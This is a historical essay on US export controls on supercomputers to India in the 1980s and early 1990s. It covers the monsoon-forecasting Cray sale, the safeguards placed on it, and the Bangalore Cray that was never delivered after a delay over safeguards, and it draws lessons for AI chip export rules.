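# Supercomputer export denials to developing countries and what they suggest for AI chip rules

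## How the United States controlled computer exports

From the 1980s the United States restricted foreign sales of its fastest computers, and it refused or delayed sales to several developing countries that it suspected of building nuclear weapons or missiles. India is the best-known case, though Brazil and China faced similar rules. Supercomputers were dual-use items, meaning they had both civilian and military uses, and a manufacturer needed a government export licence before it could deliver one. Each licence covered a given buyer and often came with conditions. The United States now licenses AI chip exports in a broadly similar way.

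*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the Commerce and Defense departments, traced the export control policy to three premises: some problems of great importance to national security need very fast computers, some countries of concern have the scientific and military skill to work on those problems, and the computers have features that make control practicable. The policy needs the first two premises to be justified and the third to be workable. Goodman and colleagues saw a strong case that all three held during the Cold War, when the main adversaries were advanced military powers such as the Soviet Union. It is less obvious whether they held for a country like India.

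### What a supercomputer was

The word "supercomputer" never had a fixed technical meaning. In the 1980s it referred to the fastest machines then available, which manufacturers built in small numbers and sold for tens of millions of dollars each. Engineers rated them in megaflops, or millions of floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of the kind of numbers used in scientific work. A gigaflops is a thousand megaflops. The Cray-1 of 1976 had a theoretical top speed of 160 megaflops. *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, gives about 235 megaflops for the Cray X-MP of the early 1980s.

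The Crays were vector computers. An ordinary "scalar" processor performs one operation per instruction, so adding two columns of a thousand numbers takes a thousand add instructions. A vector computer applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, which it streams through a very fast arithmetic unit. This suits weather and fluid-flow models, which repeat the same calculation at every point of a grid. A parallel computer instead gains speed by splitting a problem among many cheaper processors that work at the same time. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace parallel computing to American military researchers in the 1960s, but vector machines dominated the top of the market long afterwards. The Next Platform's *Nuclear Weapons Drove Supercomputing, And May Now Drive It Into The Clouds* places the general switch to massively parallel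 systems in the mid-1990s.

For both kinds of machine, the advertised figure is the peak speed, which assumes that every arithmetic unit produces a result on every clock tick. The Cray-1's clock ticked 80 million times a second, and the machine could finish one addition and one multiplication per tick, which gives the 160 megaflops. The speed a machine reaches on a real program, called its sustained speed, is lower because the program has to wait for data from memory or contains steps that must run one at a time.

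Parallel machines can fall far short of their peak speed. Suppose a programmer can divide nine-tenths of a job among 64 processors, but the last tenth has to run on one. The job then takes 0.1 + 0.9/64, or about 0.114, of its original time. That is a speed-up of 8.8, compared with a peak of 64, and it ignores the time the processors spend passing data to one another. Better programming can shrink the undivided tenth, which is why *Reports leading to national high performance computing program*, a set of American planning papers, called for progress in software and algorithms to exploit parallel systems more fully.

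Export rules relied on theoretical speed, which an official can calculate from a specification sheet. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, warns that a higher theoretical rating does not show how a machine will actually perform on a given application. Two computers on the same side of a threshold could therefore differ considerably in their usefulness to a weapon designer. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, some weapon simulations may need one processor with direct access to a large memory and would gain little from a parallel machine.

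### The argument over weapon design

Gary Milhollin, a law professor who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, made the best-known public case for refusing sales. He made it in The Washington Post (1990) and, at greater length, in *Designing the Third World Bomb* (Wisconsin Academy Review, 1990). He wrote as an advocate of strict controls, accusing the departments that favoured the sales of "export-mania". The title of the Wisconsin Project's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* suggests that the group kept up the campaign for years.

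The case for export controls starts from how weapons designers use computers. A warhead designer first simulates a proposed design, calculating the shock wave that squeezes the nuclear material, the multiplication of neutrons in the chain reaction and, for a hydrogen bomb, the fusion that follows. The team then builds the device, explodes it underground and feeds the measurements back into the computer. A missile designer lays a grid around a mathematical model of the missile and calculates the forces on the air at each point. Designers use similar methods to calculate how solid rocket fuel burns and the heat and pressure on a warhead as it re-enters the atmosphere. Milhollin argued that fast computers let a country develop a lighter, more efficient warhead with as few tests as possible, and that this matters most to countries short of money and trained people. McLoughlin and Fergusson add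 that needing fewer tests also helps a country hide its progress.

Milhollin took his main figure from "The Need for Supercomputers in Nuclear Weapons Design", a 1986 paper by the US Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories. According to the paper, a 1955-era weapon had required about 180 non-nuclear tests of its high-explosive part, and by the 1980s computation had cut the number to fewer than five. The paper seems to have been written with the department's budget in mind. The department also had a Cray recompute the yield of the Manhattan Project's bomb design, which nobody in the 1940s could determine without a test. The machine produced the correct answer in twenty minutes.

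Supporters of the sales replied that the first bomb designers had no supercomputers. McLoughlin and Fergusson mention the designers' slide rules. Milhollin agreed that lack of a supercomputer would not stop a country from making a first bomb. The Office of Technology Assessment, which had Milhollin on its advisory panel for the study, went further, saying that high-performance computers had never been essential even for fairly sophisticated nuclear weapons. The United States had developed highly advanced warheads on machines far weaker than those of the 1990s, and the Soviet Union and China had managed with even less computing power. The early American designers compensated for limited computation with wide margins of error, which made their bombs bulkier and heavier.

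Despite their rhetoric, both sides accepted that computers help with advanced weapons and that a crude bomb does not need them. The main issue is test data, because a simulation is only as good as the measurements it has been checked against. The American designers who got by with slow computers had a large stock of nuclear tests to draw on. A country that avoids testing has the strongest motive to simulate but the least data for checking its simulations. A 1998 Energy Department study, which GAO summarised, came to much the same view. It found that the value of a fast computer to a weapons programme depends on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on relevant, high-quality test data. Personal computers would be enough for an emerging nuclear state with simple designs.

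India's only nuclear test before 1998 was in 1974, so a supercomputer would probably have given its warhead designers only a modest advantage in the 1980s. The argument that it would have helped missile designers seems stronger, because they can check their calculations against wind tunnel and flight tests and don't need nuclear data.

### COCOM and the nuclear rules

The United States controlled computer exports for two reasons, under two sets of rules. The older set dealt with the Soviet bloc. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep Western goods and technology from strengthening the militaries of Communist states. Members worked from a common control list and could block one another's sales. Through the mid-1980s nearly every computer exported to a communist country needed approval, and the Commerce Department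 exempted the first personal computers only in January 1985.

The second set of controls targeted the spread of nuclear weapons and applied regardless of the buyer's alliances. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required the President to publish procedures for controlling items that could help a buyer make nuclear explosives. Commerce kept a Special Country List of states that Washington suspected of weapons work or that had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. By 1992 the list had 36 countries. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1994) describes modest aims for these controls: signalling American opposition, raising the cost of a weapons programme and buying time for diplomacy. It is fairer to judge the refusals by these aims than by whether they prevented a bomb.

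An Indian buyer had to reassure Washington about what its own scientists would do with a supercomputer and who else might gain access to it. India was on the Special Country List and had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The CIA's director, William Webster, testified to Congress in May 1989 that he saw signs of Indian work on a hydrogen bomb. Although India was not a COCOM target, the Soviet Union was its main arms supplier, and American officials worried that the many Soviet personnel in Indian industry and science would gain access to an American machine there. They feared the Soviets would use it for codebreaking, which had been the first Cray's second job after bomb design.

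### The arrangement with Japan

COCOM's rules covered only sales to Communist countries, so when Japanese firms began building supercomputers in the early 1980s, they could offer them to any other buyer Washington turned away. In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate their exports, in an arrangement officials called the Supercomputer Control Regime. American export law includes a test of foreign availability, which is whether a buyer can get a comparable item elsewhere without restriction. While the United States and Japan were the only suppliers and acted together, the fastest machines did not meet that test.

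For its first seven years, the arrangement covered about ten named computers, plus any new model that exceeded 100 megaflops. The United States published no regulations, and the Commerce Department dealt informally with the few manufacturers on each sale. The manufacturers came to see its decisions as arbitrary and to suspect that their Japanese rivals had an easier time. Milhollin described the arrangement as an agreement not to sell to developing countries that had rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That is probably too strong, since India was one of those countries and, by Milhollin's own account, had already received a Cray for weather forecasting.

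The 100-megaflops threshold soon looked low. In December 1988 Commerce proposed a public definition of 160 megaflops, the peak speed of the twelve-year-old Cray-1. In January 1990 it proposed three thresholds, at 100, 150 and 300 megaflops, with the required precautions depending mainly on the country of destination. That spring Milhollin reported that Commerce wanted to raise the definition in the Japanese arrangement from 100 to 150, while the Japanese wanted to keep it at 100. The difference was small in engineering terms, but the higher threshold would have exempted one of the machines IBM proposed to sell to Brazil, rated at 110 megaflops, from special conditions.

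IBM and Cray argued that their cheaper models were approaching 100 megaflops and that desktop workstations would soon come near supercomputer speed. Milhollin answered that the United States did not sell old Atlas missiles merely because it now had better ones. The comparison has some merit, because a given calculation needs the same computing power however fast the newest model is. But workstations, unlike Atlas missiles, were sold commercially. If ordinary workstations were going to reach 100 megaflops, refusing to export a computer at that level would lose the seller a sale but barely hinder the buyer.

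Industry got most of what it wanted. In June 1991 the United States and Japan settled on 195 Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second, a newer measure roughly equal to megaflops. In the White House announcement, Fitzwater (1991) promised simpler procedures for sales to many trading partners and strict safeguards for sales to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two governments would consult each other before every supercomputer sale to such a country. The United States never persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main group of nuclear exporters, to add supercomputers to its common control list.

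### The path of an application

A manufacturer with a buyer in India applied to the Commerce Department for an "individual validated licence", which covered a particular export to a particular buyer. The regulations required Commerce to refer nuclear-related applications to the Department of Energy, which had expertise in weapon design. From 1985, however, Energy let Commerce decide many of the less sensitive applications alone, and GAO found that Commerce also failed to refer some that it should have.

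An application went to the Subgroup on Nuclear Export Coordination if Commerce or Energy thought that other agencies should review it or that it should be denied. The subgroup's voting members were Commerce, Energy, Defense, State and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a separate agency that advocated arms control. The CIA, the National Security Council and the Joint Chiefs of Staff attended without a vote. The subgroup decided by consensus. If it could not agree, the case went to a committee of assistant secretaries, which decided by majority vote. An agency that dissented could appeal to a review board and then to the President.

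Until February 1991 no published regulation set out these upper steps, and agencies sometimes disagreed about who had final authority. In two cases in fiscal year 1990, most of the other agencies in the subgroup voted to refuse the licences, and some of them wanted a committee of the National Security Council to review the cases. Commerce did not recognise that committee's authority and issued the licences. One was for a low-speed computer going to a buyer known to have diverted earlier exports.

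The agencies leaned in predictable directions, except for the Pentagon, whose position shifted. In April 1990 Milhollin reported that Commerce and State were pushing for supercomputer sales, that the arms control agency was resisting with Energy's help, and that the Pentagon now favoured the sales after vetoing every one under President Reagan. By that winter Milhollin again counted the Pentagon among the opponents, and later votes fit that account. On applications that went from the subgroup to the assistant secretaries between March 1991 and July 1992, the Pentagon voted to refuse 63 per cent of the time, the arms control agency 50 per cent, Energy 47 per cent, Commerce 13 per cent and State 8 per cent.

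Some licence applications were neither approved nor refused. Commerce could return an application without action, the exporter could withdraw it, or it could stay pending. Across all nuclear-related items, these outcomes were far more common than formal refusals. Five agencies voted and there were three levels of appeal, so a determined opponent had many opportunities to slow a case down. A sale could then fail because nobody ever decided the licence, which amounts to denial by delay. The Office of Technology Assessment recorded the complaint that too much bureaucracy could "delay license decisions to death".

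### Five criteria and a security plan

Commerce's regulations also set out what officials should look for in the buyer's country. Milhollin listed five criteria:

- whether the country belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty;
- whether all its nuclear activities are under international inspection;
- whether it has an agreement for nuclear cooperation with the United States;
- whether its public statements and policies support non-proliferation;
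- whether it generally cooperates on non-proliferation matters.

The criteria measured a country's "non-proliferation credentials", which GAO shows were one of five factors in a case-by-case review. Officials also weighed the item's stated use, its significance for nuclear purposes, whether other countries sold it, and the assurances offered. They could even approve a sale to an organisation involved in weapons work if the item suited its other activities and they could devise conditions that gave enough confidence it would not be diverted. The procedure was therefore looser than the *Washington Post* article suggests when it treats the fact that India, Brazil and Israel met none of the criteria, by Milhollin's count, as settling whether they could import American computers.

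For a supercomputer, those conditions were set out in a security plan, also known as safeguards. The plan could include round-the-clock surveillance, limits on who could access or use the machine, and software that logged each job for later audit. Government inspections were a weak check on compliance. Kelley (1994) told the Senate in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, testimony for GAO, that the embassy officials who checked on exports typically lacked the technical knowledge to recognise a diversion and often sent local employees to inspect facilities in their own country.

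Milhollin thought a plan could work for a computer with one user and one purpose, because an auditor would easily notice a foreign program or strange data. On a university machine open to hundreds of researchers, the auditor would have to distinguish aircraft calculations from missile calculations, which use essentially the same equations. India applied for both single-purpose machines and shared university machines.

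## The weather supercomputer sold to India, 1985–1989

India first asked for a Cray supercomputer solely to forecast the monsoon. Washington turned down the model India wanted, approved a smaller one from the same family and then restricted who could use it, though people often remember the case as an American refusal.

### India's request

Rajiv Gandhi became India's prime minister in late 1984, and in 1985 India and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding on the transfer of advanced technology. That August, the CIA concluded that Gandhi was ready to expand India's economic, and particularly technological, ties with the United States, according to Firstpost's *Rajiv Gandhi signalled India was ready to enhance economic ties with US*.

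Jagdish Shukla, an Indian-born meteorologist who worked with supercomputers at NASA, traces the sale to a conversation between Gandhi and President Reagan. According to a review of Shukla's memoir on Magzter, Gandhi told Reagan over tea at New York's Waldorf Astoria in 1985 that India needed a supercomputer for monsoon forecasting, and Reagan agreed. Officials may well have raised it earlier, since Reuters reported in March 1987 that India had been trying to buy one for more than two years.

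Most of the subcontinent's farming depends on the monsoon, but India's weather service could not forecast far ahead. From 1973 to 1989 it had an IBM 360/44. According to AIDMI, an Indian disaster-research institute, the computer ran a "barotropic" model and produced forecasts for one or two days. A barotropic model treats the atmosphere as a single layer, so it can track an existing depression but not the growth of a new one from temperature differences.

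Farmers need more notice than that. *Predicting weather is hard* (Murtugudde, 2019) describes an expert panel that recommended a new centre to forecast three to ten days ahead, and the computers to do it. *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1986) reported that a supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful machines took more than 150. On the slower machines, six of the ten days would have passed before the forecast was ready.

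India's first choice was the Cray X-MP/24, and it wanted at least two of them. The first digit in Cray's numbering gives the number of processors and the rest gives the memory in millions of words, so this model had two processors and four million words of memory.

### A year of deadlock

American officials worried most that the technology would reach the Soviet Union through India. Sanger (1985) reported in *U.S. to Try to Bar Aliens From Supercomputers* that in July 1985 the Pentagon was trying to keep Soviet-bloc students and scholars away from nearly all supercomputers in the United States. A Cray in New Delhi would be harder to protect. Officials also feared that India would use the machine for defence, including bomb design, and possibly against Pakistan, Washington's main ally in South Asia.

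Washington at first wanted Americans to operate the computer and to make surprise inspections. India rejected both demands as infringements of its sovereignty. It also objected to the older models that some American officials preferred to sell. N. Seshagiri, who headed computer development for the Indian government, said that if the Americans were throwing a machine "into the garbage pit", India would not pull it out.

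India had some leverage because it could turn to Japan. It showed interest in a Japanese model despite the 1984 arrangement between Washington and Tokyo, and in November 1986 the two governments agreed on ground rules for competing over the sale. Within weeks, Washington complained that the Japanese were breaking them. The 1984 arrangement seems to have been weaker in practice than a joint refusal to sell.

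After about a year of deadlock, negotiators reached a tentative agreement on safeguards in New Delhi in December 1986. The two governments kept the terms secret. The Monitor reported a widespread belief that Washington had dropped its demands for American operators and surprise inspections. Sources close to the talks told Reuters that both sides had conceded more than their instructions allowed and had broken off to consult their governments.

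Indian officials expected the Pentagon to resist the agreement and feared that the Iran arms affair, which had thrown the Reagan administration into disarray, would delay a decision. Critics in India doubted that the country needed such a machine and attacked Gandhi's policy of modernising with imported technology.

### Reagan's approval and the smaller machine

Reagan approved the safeguards in a letter to Gandhi that the American ambassador, John Gunther Dean, delivered on 25 March 1987. He wrote that the package initialled in New Delhi provided "a satisfactory base" for exporting a supercomputer, but did not name a model. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, has published the letter.

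In his letter to Gandhi, Reagan presented the sale as one of several favours. An American company would launch an Indian satellite early, and the Pentagon had drawn up a list of technologies it could release for the Light Combat Aircraft, a fighter India was developing. In much of the rest of the letter, Reagan pressed Gandhi to use his influence with Moscow over Afghanistan and to consider Pakistan's proposals on nuclear weapons. ThePrint's *Indian-born scientist wrote to Obama on fossil fuel lobby* reports that Shukla, who thought India had paid a huge price for "a very ordinary computer", was later told that the purchase had been necessary to secure the other technology agreements.

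Two days after Dean delivered the letter, the New York Times reported that Washington was offering a less powerful machine than India had sought. Indian officials were dismayed. Reuters, in its summary of the story, described the machine at one point as "generations inferior" and at another as somewhat less powerful. The second description is the accurate one, as the specifications in Datapro Research Corporation's *Cray Research Supercomputers* (1987), a guide for computer buyers, make clear:

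| | X-MP/14 (offered) | X-MP/24 (requested) |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 1 | 2 |
| Memory | 4 million words | 4 million words |
| Clock period | 8.5 nanoseconds | 8.5 nanoseconds |
| Speed compared with a Cray-1 | 1.5 to 2.5 times | 3 to 5 times |
| List price, basic system | $5.5 million | $7.5 million |

Both models used the same processor, which peaked at about 235 megaflops, so the X-MP/24 could do at most twice as much work in a given time.

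Halving the horizontal distance between grid points in a weather model takes eight times as much computation, because there are four times as many points and the time steps must be half as long. A machine twice as fast can therefore reduce the spacing only by a factor of the cube root of two, or about a fifth, if the program divides evenly between the processors and the finer grid fits in memory. The second processor would have helped the forecasters, but they could run a modern model without it.

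The same arithmetic makes it hard to see what Washington gained by withholding the larger machine. A weapon calculation that took ten hours on the larger machine would take at most twenty on the smaller one. A Soviet engineer who got into the computer room would find the same processor in either model. Perhaps the best justification is that forecasting would leave less idle time on the smaller machine for anyone to misuse.

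### The October 1987 agreements

India accepted the smaller machine in October 1987, days before Gandhi was due in Washington. The Los Angeles Times reported in *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* that Dean and the Indian foreign secretary, K.P.S. Menon, signed two agreements on 9 October. One covered the sale of an X-MP/14, and the other set guidelines for future American computer exports to India. Until then, Cray had sold the model only to customers in Western-allied countries and to the Arabian-American Oil Company. India was the first Third World country cleared to buy it.

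Gandhi replied to Reagan the same month, in a letter held in the same National Security Archive collection. He credited the licence largely to Reagan's "personal interest and initiative" and said he hoped the model would be "upgraded quickly to fully meet our requirements". Reagan announced at the White House on 20 October, according to the Reagan Library's transcript, that the two governments would consult regularly to keep supercomputer exports to India up to date with scientific advances while protecting American technology.

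The government was more positive in public. On 12 November Krishna Kaul, a member of the upper house of parliament, asked why India was buying an inferior computer. K. Natwar Singh, the minister of state for external affairs, confirmed in a written answer, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987), that Washington did not consider the X-MP/24 "releasable". He said that the X-MP/14 met India's needs and contained the same technology, with identical processors but lower capacity. His technical description was correct, but his claim about India's needs is hard to reconcile with Gandhi's request for an upgrade a few weeks earlier. The smaller machine was probably adequate for starting a forecasting service, however.

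At a discussion of Shukla's book reported by ThePrint, Montek Singh Ahluwalia, a former senior economic official in India, gave two reasons why Washington agreed to the sale. He said that Gandhi had set C-DAC, a government computing centre, to work on an Indian supercomputer, and that the Cray model was getting old. The first reason does not fit the dates, because C-DAC began work only in 1988, after the licence. The second is more plausible, because Cray had announced the X-MP/24 in 1982 and by 1987 was selling the much faster Cray-2. Reagan's support also mattered. Shukla recalls that the president wanted India to have the computer and that the security agencies tried to stop the sale.

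### What India paid

Published prices range from about $10 million to $20 million. The Monitor's figure of $15 million dates from December 1986, before the two sides settled on a model and before Cray cut its X-MP prices early the next year. The Los Angeles Times, reporting the White House's announcement in October 1987, gave $20 million. According to the review of Shukla's memoir, India paid the "full list price" of about $10 million. Down To Earth's *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* (1994) gives 200 million rupees, or roughly $12 million to $15 million at late-1980s exchange rates.

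All these figures are well above the $5.5 million in Datapro's price list, which covered the processor, memory, power and cooling equipment and basic software. Disk drives cost about $100,000 each, and an optional solid-state storage unit cost between $750,000 and $6 million. Cray quoted maintenance separately, and the customer also needed other computers to feed work to the machine. The $15 million and $20 million figures are therefore probably estimates for a complete installation, made at different times and with different extras. None of these figures comes from the contract, so the exact price is uncertain.

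### Guards, gatekeepers and users

The Cray went to the National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting in New Delhi, which the government had created in 1988. Shukla, who was in charge of setting up the machine, remembers high fences and layers of guards with rifles around the building. Only Cray employees and American citizens could enter the computer room, and Shukla was the only person of Indian origin with access.

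Siddhartha (1996), in *Regimes of Denial and our Required Responses to Them*, a presentation for Indian industry, lists a condition of "non-nuclear" use and on-site surveillance by American government officials. In *How US sanctions spurred India to develop high-performance computing*, Dasgupta, a former deputy director at ISRO, India's space agency, recalls a gatekeeper appointed by the United States who watched who came in and what the machine was processing. Dasgupta places this after India's nuclear tests of 1998 but probably misremembers the date, since Martin and Raghuram (1996) write in *Fray over Cray* that direct American security at the centre lasted until 1994.

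Indian forecasters were not allowed near the Cray, but its design let them use it remotely. Cray did not supply terminals. Users prepared their programs and data on an ordinary "front-end" computer, which sent them to the Cray as a queue of jobs and collected the results. With a fibre-optic link, the front end could be up to a kilometre away. The design also suited surveillance, because anyone watching the queue could see each job submitted.

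These arrangements seem stricter than the compromise the Monitor described in December 1986, when Washington had supposedly dropped its demand for American operators. India may have found company staff easier to accept than American officials, because Cray normally provided on-site engineers for its customers and their presence would not have looked like foreign supervision. But Siddhartha mentions government officials, which suggests that Washington's concession either did not last or was smaller than people believed.

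The best-known test of the safeguards came in 1992. Auerbach (1993), in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, cites a Times of India report from that May that aeronautical engineers had sought time on the weather Cray for "urgent calculations" on the Light Combat Aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, but did not get it. The Indian press blamed "American highhandedness". Washington had offered other technology for the same aircraft in 1987, but had chosen each item for release. It could not easily limit what an aeronautical team learned from a supercomputer.

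Cray officials cited the episode as evidence that safeguards worked, but they had a commercial reason to say so, because the company had just lost a second Indian sale in a dispute over safeguards. The gatekeepers did turn down an open request from a military programme. That is weaker evidence that they would have caught a concealed one, such as a missile airflow calculation labelled as weather research. Still, the machine had one main user and a known set of programs, and even Milhollin, a leading opponent of the sales, thought monitoring could succeed in that situation. None of the Indian or American accounts mentions a diversion.

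Washington's strict safeguards on the one Cray also kept out work with an obvious civilian use, and they helped create customers for Indian machines. ISRO wanted to process radar images of the ground, but its own computer took 8 hours for one satellite scene and 12 to 18 hours for one taken from an aircraft. Dasgupta writes that the gatekeeper effectively ruled out the Cray, so ISRO turned to Indian parallel computers. Defence scientists also saw a need for an Indian machine. DRDO, India's defence research organisation, published a recollection in which Dr Arunachalam, the defence minister's scientific adviser, tells a colleague that the Cray is unavailable for the Light Combat Aircraft and that the only alternative is to build a supercomputer in India.

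### What the machine did for forecasting

Gandhi dedicated the Cray to the nation on 25 March 1989, two years to the day after Dean delivered Reagan's letter. According to the forecasting centre, NCMRWF, the Cray's main task was to run an atmospheric general circulation model, which divides the air around the globe into many layers of boxes and calculates how wind, temperature and moisture in each box change from one short time step to the next. For a ten-day forecast, the model has to cover the globe because weather from distant regions can reach India in that time.

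The centre used the model to forecast three to ten days ahead, while the India Meteorological Department, the national weather service, had managed one or two. It also set up a network of field units in India's farming zones to turn the forecasts into advice for farmers. NCMRWF later wrote that this advisory service proved successful and moved to the department.

The department's own forecasts came to depend on the centre too. According to a WMO summary of India's forecasting system in 1999, the department ran a regional model twice a day to forecast up to 48 hours ahead. A regional model covers a limited area, so it needs information about the weather entering at its edges. The department took this information, and the regional model's first estimate of current conditions, from the centre's global model.

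It is harder to say how much more accurate the forecasts became. Ahluwalia remembers that forecasts before 1989 were unreliable and that scientists showed Gandhi models based on statistical associations among a few variables. He believes India could not have moved to better models without a computer of this kind. His account describes the change in method fairly, but it is a recollection and doesn't compare forecasts with the weather that followed.

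India does not seem to have received the quick upgrade Gandhi had asked for. Cray could convert an X-MP/14 into an X-MP/24 at the customer's site for the difference in list price, $2 million, but NCMRWF's history of its computers mentions no such conversion. The centre acquired some parallel machines, including a PARAM from C-DAC, but the next Cray listed in the history is an SV1 from 2001. Its speed was 28.8 gigaflops, more than a hundred times the peak of the machine Gandhi had dedicated twelve years earlier.

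## The Bangalore supercomputer that was never delivered, 1989–1992

Soon after the weather forecasters in New Delhi got their Cray supercomputer, Cray built another for the Indian Institute of Science, a research university in Bangalore, but it never left the factory. American officials argued for two years over how to keep Indian scientists from using it for weapons work, and India gave up on the purchase in December 1992 without receiving a refusal.

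The fullest account is Auerbach's Washington Post article, written three months later. By then the $10 million computer, which Cray called No. 1205, had stood in the company's Wisconsin plant for about three years. Technicians had removed its outer panels and were using its electronics to test replacement parts for other machines.

### The institute's search

The institute had wanted a supercomputer since the early 1980s. Its director decided to ask the prime minister for one large gift for the institute's 75th anniversary, and the staff settled on a supercomputer, N. Balakrishnan recalls in IISc CONNECT's *My Work on National Projects Became the Driving Force of my Life* (2025). Balakrishnan, an aerospace engineer, helped survey the machines on sale around the world. V. Rajaraman, the computer scientist who later headed the new centre, began planning it in 1983, according to NIIT University,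 and the government provided 500 million rupees.

Rajaraman had already dealt with American export licensing. In *My Reminiscences of Computer Aided Design Centre* he recalls that four Indian design centres, including his own at the institute, ordered VAX 11/780 minicomputers in the mid-1980s, but the US government denied the licences. His centre bought Hewlett-Packard and Apollo workstations instead, which were also American. It also had trouble getting chip-design software. An MIT professor offered to teach a course using MIT's programs but said that export rules would stop him from leaving them behind. A group at Delft in the Netherlands then supplied its own software, including the source code. The institute later licensed the Dutch software to a state telephone manufacturer and to a defence research group that was designing an Indian version of Intel's 80386 processor. Rajaraman calls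 the American denials "a blessing in disguise". For the US government they turned out badly, because the defence research group ended up with design software that American officials had no control over.

The institute planned the supercomputer as a shared machine. Balakrishnan describes an "onion-layered" arrangement in which 90 per cent of users would work on smaller computers around the outside and the rest would have deeper access. *Cray RPi*, a former student's recollection, says the building and its cooling tower were ready around 1990. The physics department warned its students to expect a shortage of liquid nitrogen once the supercomputer arrived.

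### X-MP or Y-MP

Accounts disagree about which Cray the institute was buying. Balakrishnan says the institute proposed a Y-MP, the model that followed the X-MP in 1988. The online index to Rajaraman's *My Reminiscences of SERC Formation* lists a "CRAY YMP 132", which in Cray's numbering would have one processor and 32 million words of memory. But *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers* (Halan, 1993), a reposted newsletter item, calls No. 1205 an X-MP. The Cray history site that reprints Auerbach's article labels No. 1205 an X-MP EA, a late version of the X-MP.

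Two details in Auerbach's 1993 article suggest that the Cray was an X-MP. He wrote that the machine used "11-year-old technology", and Cray had announced the X-MP in 1982. He also wrote that the latest PARAM, the Indian parallel computer, was 28 times more powerful than the Cray. Halan gives that PARAM a peak of 6 gigaflops, which puts the Cray at about 214 megaflops, close to the X-MP's peak of about 235 per processor. *Supercomputing in Queensland 1993* gives 666 megaflops for a two-processor Y-MP, or 333 per processor, which would make PARAM only 18 times faster than a single Y-MP processor.

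The institute therefore probably asked for a Y-MP, and Cray built it an X-MP. None of the accounts explains the change. Washington had already made India take a smaller Cray than it wanted for weather forecasting, and students in Bangalore believed this was happening again. *Cray RPi* recalls talk that the Americans would supply only an old Cray-1. The model is wrong, but the recollection is consistent with the institute having to accept an older design.

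### Two years over safeguards

Milhollin had objected to the sale in his April 1990 Washington Post article because the institute did research useful for missiles. Its scientists studied supersonic combustion and the stresses on rocket bodies. He pointed out that India's first intermediate-range missile, launched in 1989, used a solid-fuel first stage from the civilian space programme, so civilian rocket research could end up in weapons.

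Balakrishnan's recollections largely bear him out. As a student at the institute, he worked on the guidance system of a surface-to-air missile, and he later took on the project's second phase. He says that the whole aerospace department was working on defence projects in those days, and that his research on identifying targets would have been impossible without the supercomputer centre. American officials had good reason to ask whether the Cray would be used to design missiles, though none of this proves that it would have been.

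Commerce, State and, for the time being, the Pentagon favoured the sale. They proposed a security plan under which American government inspectors would visit the site to see who had used the computer and for what. The arms control agency and the Department of Energy wanted to refuse, because India did not meet Commerce's own criteria.

President Bush tried to settle several such cases at once. On 13 December 1990 his press secretary, Fitzwater (1990), announced that Bush had approved some of the long-pending computer licences for Brazil, India and China, on condition of "stringent safeguards". He named no buyers, but the announcement came almost exactly two years before the Bangalore sale collapsed, which matches Auerbach's "two-year dispute". The institute's Cray may therefore well have been among the approvals, which would explain why the argument from then on was about safeguards rather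 than whether to sell.

The disagreement continued after Bush's decision because the agencies still had to agree on what "stringent" meant. By that winter, Milhollin again counted the Pentagon among the opponents. The June 1991 agreement with Japan required strict safeguards for buyers outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Fitzwater warned that the governments might still deny some applications.

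According to Halan, the United States proposed stationing Cray representatives at the institute to make sure nobody used the system for weapons development, and the Indian government balked. India had accepted Cray staff at the weather centre, where they guarded a machine with one main user and one purpose, but at the institute they would have been watching a whole university's research. Lisa Kjaer, Cray's director of international trade affairs, told Auerbach that the Indians were angry about having to give up control over how they used the computer.

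In May 1992 the Indian press reported that the weather centre had turned away aeronautical engineers, which made concessions harder. That month the United States also imposed sanctions on India's space agency over a purchase of Russian rocket technology (State Department, *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups*, 1992). Nothing links the sanctions to the Cray, though they are unlikely to have helped the negotiations.

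Auerbach blames the delay on "stubborn foot dragging by arms control specialists", encouraged by campaigners outside the government. But India also contributed to the delay by resisting a condition that might have got the licence approved.

In *Us Security Clampdown A Virus For Computer Majors* (1998), Ahmed and Mazumdar gave a different explanation, writing that Washington set a ceiling of 900 MTOPS in 1991 and that this forced Cray to abandon the sale. This is probably wrong. The official threshold that year was 195 MTOPS, and computers above it needed safeguards but were not banned. A ceiling of 900 MTOPS would also have allowed a one-processor X-MP, and even the two-processor Y-MP in Queensland. Balakrishnan, like Auerbach, blames the failure on delay.

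### How delay worked as a denial

An agency that wanted to stop the sale only had to prolong the debate, by asking for another safeguard or appealing to a higher committee. A formal refusal would have needed a majority and would have annoyed an Indian government that Washington was courting. It would also have fit poorly with Bush's policy statement of December 1990, which promised exporters "prompt review" and a presumption that the government would approve their applications.

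Meanwhile the computer was losing value. Cray built No. 1205 in about 1990 to a design that was already eight years old. After the sale fell through, the company could not find another buyer because, as Halan notes, $10 million would now buy a newer system from the lower end of Cray's own range. The institute had committed its money to a machine that compared worse with the alternatives each year. At some point a buyer does better to withdraw, even if the licence might come through the following month.

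Delay also left everyone involved unsure of the outcome. When some supercomputer sales to Israel had stalled, Milhollin complained in MERIP's *Washington Watch* (1990), a column in an American journal on the Middle East, that the government would not confirm that the deals were dead, "so I can't declare victory". If the institute had been refused in 1990 or 1991, it would at least have known to spend its money on something else.

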